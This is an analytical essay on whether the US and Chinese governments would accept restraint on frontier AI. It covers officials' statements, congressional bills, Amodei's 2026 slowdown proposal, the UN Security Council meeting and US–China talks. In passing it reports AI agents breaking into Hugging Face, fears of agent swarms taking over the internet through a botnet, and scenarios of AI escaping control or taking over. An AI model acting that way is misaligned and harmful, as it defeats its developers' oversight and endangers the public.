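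The US government's complaints about Chinese AI are different. The Action Plan calls for CAISI to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and for American diplomats to counter Chinese influence in the international bodies that set AI standards. On September 8, 2026, the FBI and two other agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and others of extracting billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) from American models, possibly with the Chinese government's knowledge. *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*, a Bloomberg report in the Straits Times, describes the accusation.

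These complaints are about propaganda, influence and theft. If the *shared danger* reading were right, officials would also worry about a Chinese laboratory losing control of its AI, but they don't mention that in any of these complaints.

### Bessent on a Chinese lead

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has made the starkest statements about China. He matters more on this subject than his title suggests, since he describes himself as one of the key people in charge of American AI policy and the main official responsible for economic relations with China.

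At an event held by the conservative outlet Breitbart News on September 8, he said, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this." He added that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter", and America's large defense budget would not protect the country. The Straits Times suggests that he was aiming his remarks at Americans who object to data centers being built near their homes. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*, apparently covering the same remarks, reports that he also criticized the big technology companies for explaining AI badly to the public.

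So Bessent was making a case for construction to a domestic audience. He may have been sincere, but he was trying to overcome local opposition to data centers, which gave him a reason to describe the alternative as the end of the world. The danger he described was also that America would lose its lead, and nothing in the quoted remarks implies that the technology would be dangerous if America kept it.

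In June, Treasury Secretary Bessent told the Economic Club of New York that China getting ahead was the "biggest risk" on AI, according to Seth (2026), in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. A Chinese account with a hostile headline, 观察者网's *美财长大放厥词* (2026), adds that he put this risk above people's worries about safety and unemployment.

Bessent sounds different when he talks only about American AI. At a White House briefing in May, reporters asked whether the government should do more to protect infrastructure and the financial system from advanced models. He replied that officials were "working on the exact calculus between innovation and safety", according to IANS's *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent*. That answer treats AI as a *manageable risk*. His statements are consistent if he thinks AI's dangers can be balanced against its benefits as long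 as the United States does the balancing.

### Would Washington stop if Beijing did?

Officials seldom face this question directly. Vance came close in May 2025, when Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, asked him whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know. He worried that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might find themselves enslaved to "P.R.C.-mediated A.I." He also said he had read a scenario by Kokotajlo in which a race between the two countries may end with AI taking over, so he already knew of this danger.

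Vance answered as a player in an assurance game would. He objected to pausing *alone*, and his objection would be much weaker if China verifiably paused too. His answer is therefore better evidence that mutual restraint is possible than any of the statements by Bessent or Trump described here. It is still weak evidence, because he did not say that the United States would stop if China did, and Douthat had asked about a pause in an emergency, not about giving up frontier AI.

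Bessent is less open to a pause. NDTV Profit quotes him as saying, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." He gives China's behavior as the reason, so a Chinese pause would in principle remove that reason, but he says China won't do it.

Douthat asked Trump a related question in a *60 Minutes* interview on November 6, 2026, three days after the Republicans lost both houses of Congress. Trump was "in a surprisingly reflective mood", according to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026). Lautier writes that Douthat reminded Trump that some AI executives put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 percent.

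Business Standard's *Trump says he threatened AI executive with arrest over security concerns* quotes Trump as saying that "China's gonna have it", so an America without it would be at "an unbelievable disadvantage". He also said that "the risk is not nearly as real as they talk" and that it could be managed.

Better evidence of the danger might change Trump's mind if he builds AI because he thinks the danger is small, but it might not if he builds because he is certain that China will, as in the worked example. He mentioned China first, but the order of two remarks in a television interview is weak evidence of which reason matters more to him. Douthat had also asked whether America should accept the risks to stay ahead, not what it should do if China offered to stop.

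Trump did say in the interview, "I don't mind guardrails," and that he was "absolutely" open to working with Democrats on AI safety, provided the rules did not leave the United States in "a deep second position". This was a softer line than in September, when he called talk of an AI takeover a "hoax", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* notes that he previously preferred to let companies police themselves, and that it remains unclear how much regulation he would accept. His condition rules out any measure that would lose America its lead, but it would allow many of the lower rungs of the ladder of restraint, including incident reports and testing. It might even allow a halt that truly bound both countries, though Trump did not suggest one.

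As an example of a guardrail, Trump said that an executive at one of the big AI companies had been "doing something bad with AI", that the government told him to kiss his wife good night because he was going to jail in the morning, and that he then "totally changed everything". Trump did not name the man or the offense, so the story is hard to check. He told a similar story in September about Anthropic, which his administration had labeled a security risk and barred from government work. "We shut them down fast," he told Fox News, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump defends US AI guardrails, cites Anthropic blacklist*, although a federal judge had since ruled the move illegal. In both stories the danger is a person or company that misbehaves, and a threat from the government fixes it, which would not help against a system that its own developer could not stop.

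Trump may also have reasons for optimism that have little to do with the technology. Kelly and Feng (2026), in *With AI, what's more important for the U.S. — winning or safety?*, point to the people around him, including Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Sacks, who dismisses worries about AI risk as "doomerism". They also note that companies are investing roughly $1 trillion in data centers this fiscal year, which is helping to support the American economy.

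### What officials assume about China

Two of the arguments made in Washington rest on the assumption that China is determined to build frontier AI. One is that China will build the most powerful systems first if America does not. The other is that China might promise to hold back and then, as Feng puts it, "flake out", using the time to overtake the United States. These arguments call for different responses. If Beijing would never agree to limits, there is nothing to negotiate, but if it would agree and then cheat, the problem is verification, which inspections and intelligence could at least reduce.

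Feng questions the first assumption. She notes that Chinese planning documents show a government that wants to develop and apply AI as fast as possible, but that it is arguably not in China's interest to build a model that could turn on humanity. Her reading fits the Chinese texts, and it shows that "China won't pause" is a prediction, though US officials state it as fact. It does not show that Beijing would stop.

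Some former senior officials are less certain. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman describe eight possible worlds in a Foreign Affairs article. Judging by Sullivan's interview with PBS, the worlds differ in whether superintelligence is near, whether a country that falls behind can catch up, and whether China is racing to build superintelligence. The case for racing is strongest if superintelligence is near, catching up is hard and China is racing. Trump and Bessent speak as if at least the last of these conditions were certain.

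Bessent also said in June that China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead, and that America therefore had to stay ahead. On this view, if the United States slowed down, China would lose its reason to talk, so even an American official who wanted an agreement would have to keep racing to reach one. A lead may help, but Bessent had said in May that China was "trailing substantially", and a country that far ahead could presumably pause at least briefly without losing its lead. Like the people Qian spoke to, he did not say in these remarks how large a lead would be enough.

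The assumption could also help make itself true. Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Chinese think tank, said that China would "never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance" and that this was why it was so committed to AI leadership, according to NDTV Profit. Gao does not speak for the government, but he gave American ambitions as a reason for Chinese ones, much as Bessent gives Chinese ambitions as a reason for American ones. Analysts told CBS News, for *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, that the race could take all of humanity "off a cliff".

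Trump also told CBS that "China has no guardrails, by the way." This is wrong. Since 2023, Chinese companies have had to register public chatbots and similar services with the CAC and pass a security assessment. But those rules deal more with content than with loss of control, and Xi could override them. Trump made a similar point when he told Fox News that "President Xi is the guardrail". His criticism is odd because days later he wrote that the only guardrail American AI needed was a strong and smart president.

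The mistake matters for any negotiation, because an official who believes that China does not regulate AI will see every American rule as an advantage for China and will not consider which Chinese rules the two countries could build on.

### Congress

Members of Congress have been more willing than the White House to treat superintelligence as a danger in itself, but few have sponsored or cosponsored legislation that does so.

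In June 2025 the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing whose title said that American AI "must lead". Jill Tokuda, a committee member and Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether any country, including the United States, could lose control of an advanced system that the whole world would then have to deal with. Her question, asked in a committee that exists to counter China, closely fits the *shared danger* reading, but a question at a hearing does not commit anyone to a policy.

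The most demanding bill came that September from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers of the most advanced systems to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing, including for the risk of loss of control. Any company that released a system without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to advise Congress on what to do if AI approached superintelligence, with nationalization among the options. The bill would bind American companies whatever China did, so its sponsors evidently do not think that Chinese competition is reason enough to leave those companies unregulated. It had no other sponsors when they introduced it, and a company whose system passed the tests could still go on to build a stronger one.

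Senator Bernie Sanders went further in one respect when he called in December 2025 for a moratorium on new data centers that would not wait for China to do the same. The moratorium would slow frontier AI, but his reasons were largely about jobs, wealth and democratic control, so his proposal doesn't show that he thinks nobody should build frontier AI.

The measures with broad support are much milder. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws, even though the ban's supporters had argued that a patchwork of state rules would help China. The annual defense act that Congress passed in December 2025 required the Pentagon to set up a committee to study the path to AGI, the risks, and what rivals were doing. The act passed the House 312 to 112 and the Senate 77 to 20, but it covers all of defense policy, and hardly anyone can have voted for it because of the committee.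 The committee is also meant to prepare the military for AGI, which assumes that someone will build it.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, with power over budgets, hearings and subpoenas. That makes new safety rules more likely, particularly if Trump meant what he told CBS. The effect on the chances of an agreement with China is much less clear, because Democrats could want tighter rules at home and still distrust Beijing as much as Bessent does.

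## How both governments answered the 2026 calls to slow down

In September 2026, Amodei publicly asked for slower AI progress, Altman and Musk backed him, and the US and Chinese governments both replied within two days. Officials can usually choose which questions about AI they answer, but they had less choice this time, so their replies are the nearest thing so far to a direct test of whether either government wants restraint. The test is flawed because the request came from a company rather than a government, and because some of its terms would have kept China behind.

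### What the developers asked for

The campaign began in late July with "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter on automated AI research signed by more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies. In such research, AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories wrote that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of progress across the industry, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

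The open letter from frontier lab employees doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* says the letter calls for neither a stop nor a pause, and argues that no company or country can slow things down alone. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, also reads it as a request to prepare for later coordination, though he would go somewhat further. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes developers who increasingly agree that a slowdown may be necessary but think no company can risk slowing down alone.

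Amodei asked for the slowdown itself on September 12. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer because it now helps build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also cites the Hugging Face break-in and fears that a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet within six to 12 months, using a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

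He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones they had. He argues that even an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. He says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so he is not asking anyone to give up frontier AI.

Several of his proposals concern China, and they would limit different people.

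| Proposal | Whose work it would limit | Needs Beijing's consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators working inside each company | Anthropic's at once, and other developers' if governments require it | No |
| Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | Companies in democratic countries | No |
| No sales of powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and action against smuggling, remote use of foreign data centers, model theft and distillation | Chinese companies | No |
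| A ban on AI help with biological weapons, and testing of powerful models before release | Both countries | Yes |
| A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement | Both countries | Yes |

Amodei accepts that slowing AI worldwide will require China's cooperation. He also says that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" for the United States and the world (quoted in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). He writes that Chinese projects would run risks of losing control that American companies are carefully preventing, and that even if they avoided those risks, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

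Bauschard objects that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control but then assumes that China's AI will stay obedient. This isn't quite fair, since Amodei writes that Chinese projects might fail to control their AI. His argument is weaker where it assumes that American companies would do much better. He says that incidents similar to the Hugging Face break-in but less severe have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

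The restrictions on China also have a practical purpose in Amodei's plan. He wants an extra year or two, but thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is about six or seven months behind, and that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if Chinese companies could not follow closely behind American ones through distillation and other means. On these figures, the present lead is too short for the slowdown he wants, while the longer one would be just about enough. Dropping the restrictions would therefore mean giving up much of the slowdown, unless China slows down too.

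According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei argues that widening the lead over the next three to five years could give the two countries more room to negotiate limits later, but his own six to 12 months would be long past by then. He would start with the narrow agreements, though he says his steps need not happen strictly in order. The speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which bears most directly on loss of control, is one of the more ambitious measures that would come later.

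The conditions were not new either. In an earlier paper, Anthropic had urged the US government to tighten chip controls and disrupt distillation so that democracies could secure a "commanding lead" by 2028. A Chinese official could reasonably see the slowdown as a new justification for a policy Anthropic already supported.

### The first replies

Trump answered on September 13 that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He also said that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*.

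Trump refused because of the race with China, even though Amodei's plan would slow American companies only by as much as they lead. He may have doubted that anyone could limit a slowdown so precisely, or he may not have wanted to give up any of the lead for safety.

The Trump administration had already held back particular models. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, Fortune reports, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found it had similar capabilities. The White House later backed steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators. So Trump rejected a slower pace for the industry, but he did not oppose every measure that might slow a company down.

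On Monday, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance and serve no one's interest. He was answering a question about Amodei's essay, according to *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, which also says that the ministry wanted all parties to work together on AI. NDTV Profit adds that the ministry said AI affected the "well-being of all humanity" and called for its development to be "open and inclusive".

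The two reports disagree about what Guo was rejecting. NDTV Profit says that China pushed back against calls to slow AI development, whereas the Associated Press says that it hit back at a call for the United States to curb China's AI. Guo's quoted words fit the Associated Press's description better, because they deal with governance and rivalry and do not mention how fast anyone should build AI. He may have avoided the question of pace, which would have let him criticize Amodei without committing China to anything.

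Chinese state media were more specific. The Global Times published an editorial on Sunday that called the essay a "Cold War playbook". ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU.* (2026) lists the three measures the editorial objected to: the ban on selling chips and chipmaking equipment, the campaign against distillation, and better security to stop the theft of model weights (the parameters that hold what a model has learned). None of these is a limit on the pace of AI. The editorial also accused Amodei of wanting to "strangle" China's development first and negotiate afterwards. "Strangle" is a hostile word, but Amodei does want to widen the lead before negotiating the more demanding limits.

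The editorial also argued against him that excluding China would increase "risks of loss of control in global AI development", as quoted by NDTV. It thus treated loss of control as a danger to everyone, but used that danger as a reason to give China access to technology. The passages quoted in news reports do not argue for slowing down.

Other Chinese commentary questioned Amodei's motives. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) carried a Global Times report in which an expert called his rhetoric "hostile" and "groundless". China Daily called the essay and the support for it a coordinated response to Chinese competition, partly meant to keep investors enthusiastic about American AI. "A global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global," it wrote, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's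 call to put brakes on AI development*. But it also said China and the United States should cooperate where neither could manage the consequences alone, and it welcomed the safety talks the two governments were planning.

Newspapers can be harsher than ministries because their editorials do not commit the government, but China's commerce ministry also criticized the essay, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). In a related dispute, the ministry rejected a US advisory accusing Chinese companies of distillation, and said Washington was seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry".

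Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute's Center for China Analysis, told the Associated Press that each country wants to keep the other from gaining a technological chokepoint over it. She said the obvious question for Beijing is what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricts China's access to advanced computing. Her reading explains why Chinese officials would dislike the conditions regardless of how dangerous they thought AI was.

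### The Security Council meeting of September 23

Ten days later, both governments addressed the subject again at the UN Security Council. France called the meeting and invited Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, to speak.

Amodei's requests were milder than those in his essay. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he asked for narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons; ways to evaluate frontier models and verify commitments; and common testing standards with a system for reporting serious incidents. In Xinhua's account, he did not ask for a slower pace or restrictions on China.

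Altman came closer to asking for a halt, saying that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could align them, monitor them and keep them safe. Tegmark proposes similar rules for AGI but wants governments to enforce them, whereas Altman was describing how companies should behave. Delangue saw the greatest danger in an "asymmetry of powerful AI", including between a few countries and the rest of the world, and recommended more use of open-source tools.

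Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said AI's rapid progress was "not a reason to pause its further development" or to restrict it through new global institutions. According to dpa-AFX, he also said international dialogue must not drift towards global governance. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reports that he wanted governments to build their own expertise and use international cooperation to share good practices.

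He cited Trump's remarks to the UN General Assembly that week, saying that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control of superintelligence". The administration uses "superintelligence" broadly, so this rules out much more than a treaty on machines more capable than people. Yet Amodei's narrowest request resembled Trump's proposal on biological weapons a year earlier, though Trump had wanted to use AI to enforce a ban on those weapons, not to restrict AI.

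China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cooperation across borders. He wanted large technology companies to accept legal regulation and public oversight. On military AI, he asked governments to avoid an arms race and make sure humans always have the final say, 經濟通 reports. He said the world should give development and safety equal weight (发展与安全并重), which rules out stopping development but might allow slowing it.

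Much of Fu's speech concerned access. He criticized exclusive "small circles" that force countries to choose sides, and attempts by "certain major Powers" to keep their lead through monopoly. He said AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. He warned that such exclusion would put global security in "serious jeopardy" by splitting technical standards and making systems incompatible. The Global Times, by contrast, had warned of a greater risk of loss of control.

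No government quoted in these accounts offered to slow its own developers. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, came closest. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, he argued that the speed of AI development must match people's ability to understand, assess and control its risks. Russia's representative wanted humans to stay in control of AI and each country to decide how. Russia's position would suit both Washington and Beijing, since neither would have to accept inspectors from the other.

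### Did Beijing refuse restraint, or only these terms?

Beijing clearly refused the terms, but it is much less certain whether it also refused restraint. The most detailed Chinese objections concern chips, distillation and exclusion, and would apply equally to American restrictions unrelated to slowing AI. ABC Color compares the editorial's argument to Beijing's usual answer to criticism of its military spending, which is that China threatens nobody and Washington is trying to hold it back. Because officials can give that answer to almost any American complaint, it is weak evidence of their view of this one.

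Beijing also had no offer that it could accept. Amodei cannot sign an agreement for the United States. The US president can, but he had rejected the slowdown the day before Guo spoke.

But Chinese officials could themselves have offered to slow down if the United States did the same and lifted its chip controls. The offer would have carried little risk as long as Trump was likely to refuse, and it would have embarrassed him. In the game models, a lasting halt also favors the country that is behind. None of the reported Chinese statements includes such an offer. That is mild evidence that Beijing doesn't want a slower pace, or at least doesn't want to be held to one. It might also mean that officials had no time to agree on a proposal, or didn't want to disrupt the summit planned for September 24.

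Trump's refusal is more informative than Beijing's because he rejected terms that suited the United States. They would have kept its lead and its chip controls, and the request came from American companies that would themselves have had to slow down. He ruled out a voluntary slowdown during the race more clearly than he ruled out a deal that binds China, because Amodei's plan did not include a Chinese commitment.

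ChinaTalk's analysis also weakens his reason for refusing. If American companies waited an extra six months before releasing each model, Chinese companies would get newer models to learn from about six months later, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on American companies' computing power or research methods would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. If this is right, the United States could slow down somewhat without an agreement, and Beijing was right to expect that a slower pace on these terms would leave China in second place.

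### What a public refusal can reveal

Trump was speaking to Americans who might see any slowdown as surrender, and Guo was speaking to countries that Beijing hopes will adopt its plan for global governance. A government that hoped for a deal might also reject the first terms, especially if they came from someone who couldn't negotiate. Despite their public hostility, the two countries were planning to discuss frontier AI risks that same month, according to unnamed sources cited by NDTV.

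The replies show that neither government was eager to slow down. The developers themselves had just said that AI might soon escape control, which gave any leader who believed it an unusually good opportunity to say so, but neither Trump nor Guo did. That counts against the idea that both governments already see a shared danger and are only waiting for someone to ask. The replies do not show how either government would respond in private to an offer that included inspections.

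### Would a fairer offer have been a better test?

Amodei's language gave Beijing an easy reason to refuse. Lorenzo Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, says it is unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, he suggests starting from what both countries stand to lose, as the Cold War arms talks did. But softer wording would not change the chip controls, which Lee's question is about.

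No single offer would make both a Chinese refusal and a Chinese acceptance easy to interpret. If an offer removed the restrictions themselves, a refusal would be more informative, because Beijing could no longer blame terms that kept it behind. But an acceptance would be less informative, since a country that is losing has reason to accept equal restraint even if it does not fear AI. Fear of AI would be a much more likely explanation if China accepted Amodei's actual terms, which would leave it behind.

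If both countries slow down instead of halting, the one in front probably stays in front. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) predicts that China will not agree to a deal that puts it permanently in second place, and concludes that the United States must be ready to threaten China with "throttling" to get a mutual deal. Because China would be agreeing under threat of restrictions, its acceptance would again be poor evidence that it fears AI, though the agreement might still be useful.

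In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing, and try to slow China down. Lifland thinks an agreement is probably necessary because making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China.

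An American pause would be a better test of Beijing, because the United States would be giving something up and a Chinese official could hardly dismiss the pause as a trick to get ahead. But it would also reduce the American lead before anyone knew how Beijing would respond, and Washington would have to accept a pause when Trump had just rejected a much weaker version of the policy.

Amodei has not moved in that direction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, he applauds the new incident channel with China but still wants the United States to pursue coordination "while also holding the line on export controls". He calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. His five principles for American legislation include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Congress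 could impose these limits on American companies without China's agreement.

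## The record of US–China talks on AI

While both governments were publicly turning down Amodei's proposed slowdown, their officials were preparing for talks on AI. Talks between governments, known as Track 1, are a stronger test of a government's position than speeches, because the two sides have to agree on something both can announce. But a government can also have other reasons to talk, such as calming a trade dispute.

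Since 2024 the two governments have held one meeting devoted to AI, one session on AI within trade talks, and four presidential meetings that produced an outcome on AI. The last column of the table places each outcome on the five-rung ladder of restraint, which has exchanging incident reports at the bottom and a halt at the top.

| Date and place | Who led | What came of it | How the two accounts differ | Rung |
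|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Geneva | US security officials and diplomats; a Chinese foreign ministry department head | An exchange of views | Each side reported its complaint about the other | None |
| November 2024, Lima | Biden and Xi | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Hardly at all | 2 |
| May 2026, Beijing | Trump and Xi | A government dialogue on AI, to begin later | Washington stressed non-state actors; Beijing stressed development and governance | None |
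| September 2026, New York | Bessent and He Lifeng | A first session of the dialogue | Few details from either side | None |
| September 2026, Washington | Trump and Xi | More dialogue, and a channel for AI incidents | "Super intelligence" or "artificial intelligence" | 1 |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | Trump and Xi | A pledge of more cooperation on AI | Only US officials reported a point on military decisions | 2, if the US account is right |

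### Geneva, Lima and the gap in 2025

Biden and Xi arranged the Geneva meeting at their California summit in November 2023. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, and Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese one. The two sides issued no joint statement, and neither made any promise about its own conduct. The Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions and wanted the United Nations to be the main venue for governing AI.

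In Lima six months later, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this in almost the same words, and added that they should develop military AI prudently. Human control of that nuclear decision appears to be the only limit on the use of AI that both have put in writing.

China moved further than the United States to reach the agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Washington had already made the same pledge with Britain and France, and in May 2024 an American official publicly invited China and Russia to match it. But neither country was known to want AI to launch its nuclear missiles, so Beijing probably gave up little. A government could also make this promise because it thinks AI makes mistakes, without believing that AI might escape everyone's control.

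Trump took office in January 2025, and the two governments are not known to have held any dedicated talks on AI that year. When he met Xi in South Korea in October, Xi listed AI among several possible areas for cooperation, according to the Chinese account, but the meeting was mostly about trade. An AFP report, TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, notes that little cooperation followed the nuclear statement and that China was set on narrowing the American lead. The talks were a much smaller effort than MIRI's proposed halt, which could last for decades, and they did not continue under the next president.

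### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. The following Tuesday, Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. According to TAG24, he said the two countries should work together to develop and govern AI so that it serves "the progress of human civilization".

During the summit, Bessent had described a narrower purpose, a protocol to keep criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. Anthropic's Mythos had recently exposed serious weaknesses in widely used software, and banks were rushing to fix their systems.

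China's obligations would differ under these two descriptions. A strict protocol might have burdened China more than the United States, because open-weight models are hard to keep away from non-state actors. Guo does not mention the protocol in the quoted remarks, and it is not among the reported outcomes of the later summits.

Bessent also said that the United States would put "US best practices, US values" into AI and "roll those out to the world". That sounds more like exporting American rules than negotiating shared ones. The title of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the trip is about historic deals for American workers, farmers and industry, so AI was not the achievement Washington most wanted to advertise.

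### Washington, September 2026

The dialogue took four months to begin, after the disagreement over scope and timing that Newspim reported. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a spokesman for China's commerce ministry announced the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI under their economic and trade consultation mechanism. The two governments had already met on AI in Geneva two years earlier.

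Who runs the dialogue affects how to interpret its results. Diplomats and security officials had held the talks in Geneva, but the officials now in charge were also bargaining over tariffs. Sun Chenghao of CISS, the Tsinghua research center, had told AFP in May that leaving chip exports to separate meetings might create a better atmosphere. When the same officials handle trade and AI, either side can offer a concession on one to gain something on the other. If Beijing accepted a safety measure in exchange for lower tariffs, that would be poor evidence that it feared AI.

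Expectations for Xi's visit were low. The leaders had discussed AI guardrails in May without signing anything (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). At the White House, Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control and Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, noted that what Trump was saying didn't match what his officials were doing.

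The visit nevertheless produced the most concrete result since Lima. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and to open a communication channel for AI-related incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

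#### The incident channel

Bessent later described the channel as a direct way for each country to alert the other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Chinese wording, "AI-related incidents", could cover much more. Neither phrase specifies what each government would have to report, how quickly, or to which office.

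The attack on Hugging Face shows why the definition matters. If the channel covers only incidents that do damage inside the other country, Washington might have had nothing to report. Including near misses would have required Washington to tell its main rival that a leading American developer had failed to contain its agents. The broader rule would be more embarrassing to follow, but a government worried about a shared danger would want it in order to learn about failures that could happen in its own laboratories.

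A narrow channel would still be useful, because an early call could stop either side from mistaking an accident for an attack. But a government would want that protection even if it feared only its rival's AI.

#### The term "super intelligence"

The White House said that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. The Chinese foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording" and that all parties could go on discussing the matter, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The reply politely avoided a quarrel without committing China to the new term, and Beijing's account of the Shenzhen meeting still used "artificial intelligence".

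The Trump administration uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, which could make a future agreement harder to explain. Trump told the APEC summit that the United States was "proud to be the world leader in superintelligence", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In this sense of the word, a treaty against superintelligence would ban something that America already has. Negotiators who wanted to ban only systems far more capable than people would need another name for them.

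### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent said the coming summit would advance the new dialogue, which was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reports. Besides the exchange of testing practices, he expected the two countries to discuss how to keep human judgment in command of the technology. He added that they should have no illusions about their differences.

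It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place as a separate meeting. Reports from Shenzhen describe what the presidents discussed on November 19 but mention no session between AI officials. The two countries' new trade council met on November 13, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The AI round may have taken place quietly, or the presidents' meeting may have replaced it.

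In the Chinese account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". He said something similar at WAIC in July, but here he was speaking to the only other leader whose country has companies at the frontier. According to the Chinese readout, as reported in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, both sides also pledged greater cooperation on AI.

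Americans learned about the meeting largely through interviews. On the day of the meeting, the White House issued *ICYMI* (2026), a release promoting a Fox News interview Trump had given from Shenzhen the night before.

#### "Minimum guardrails"

The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from Trump's NBC interview on November 19. BigGo Finance reports that he said he and Xi thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails but "didn't get into the definition".

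His exact words are uncertain because the BigGo article, which converts dollar amounts into yen, seems to be a translation. It reports that Trump opposed "strong regulations" on superintelligence in remarks that day, but VOA quotes what appear to be the same remarks as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". If Trump opposes only "globalist" regulation, he might accept a strict deal with China that only the two countries ran, but he could not if he opposes all strong regulation.

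Trump's next remarks fit the second description better. At the White House on November 20, he said of super intelligence, "Problem is, it may be too super," and said that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, calls this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China, and says he gave no details.

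Trump's "too super" remark is one of the few times he has described the technology itself, rather than China having it, as the problem. He also had political reasons to sound careful. Voters from both parties had just shown that they opposed unlimited growth in data centers, and a series of technology outages had led him to replace his cyber director. At the same press conference he said, "Whoever wins SI wins," according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), which cites CBS News.

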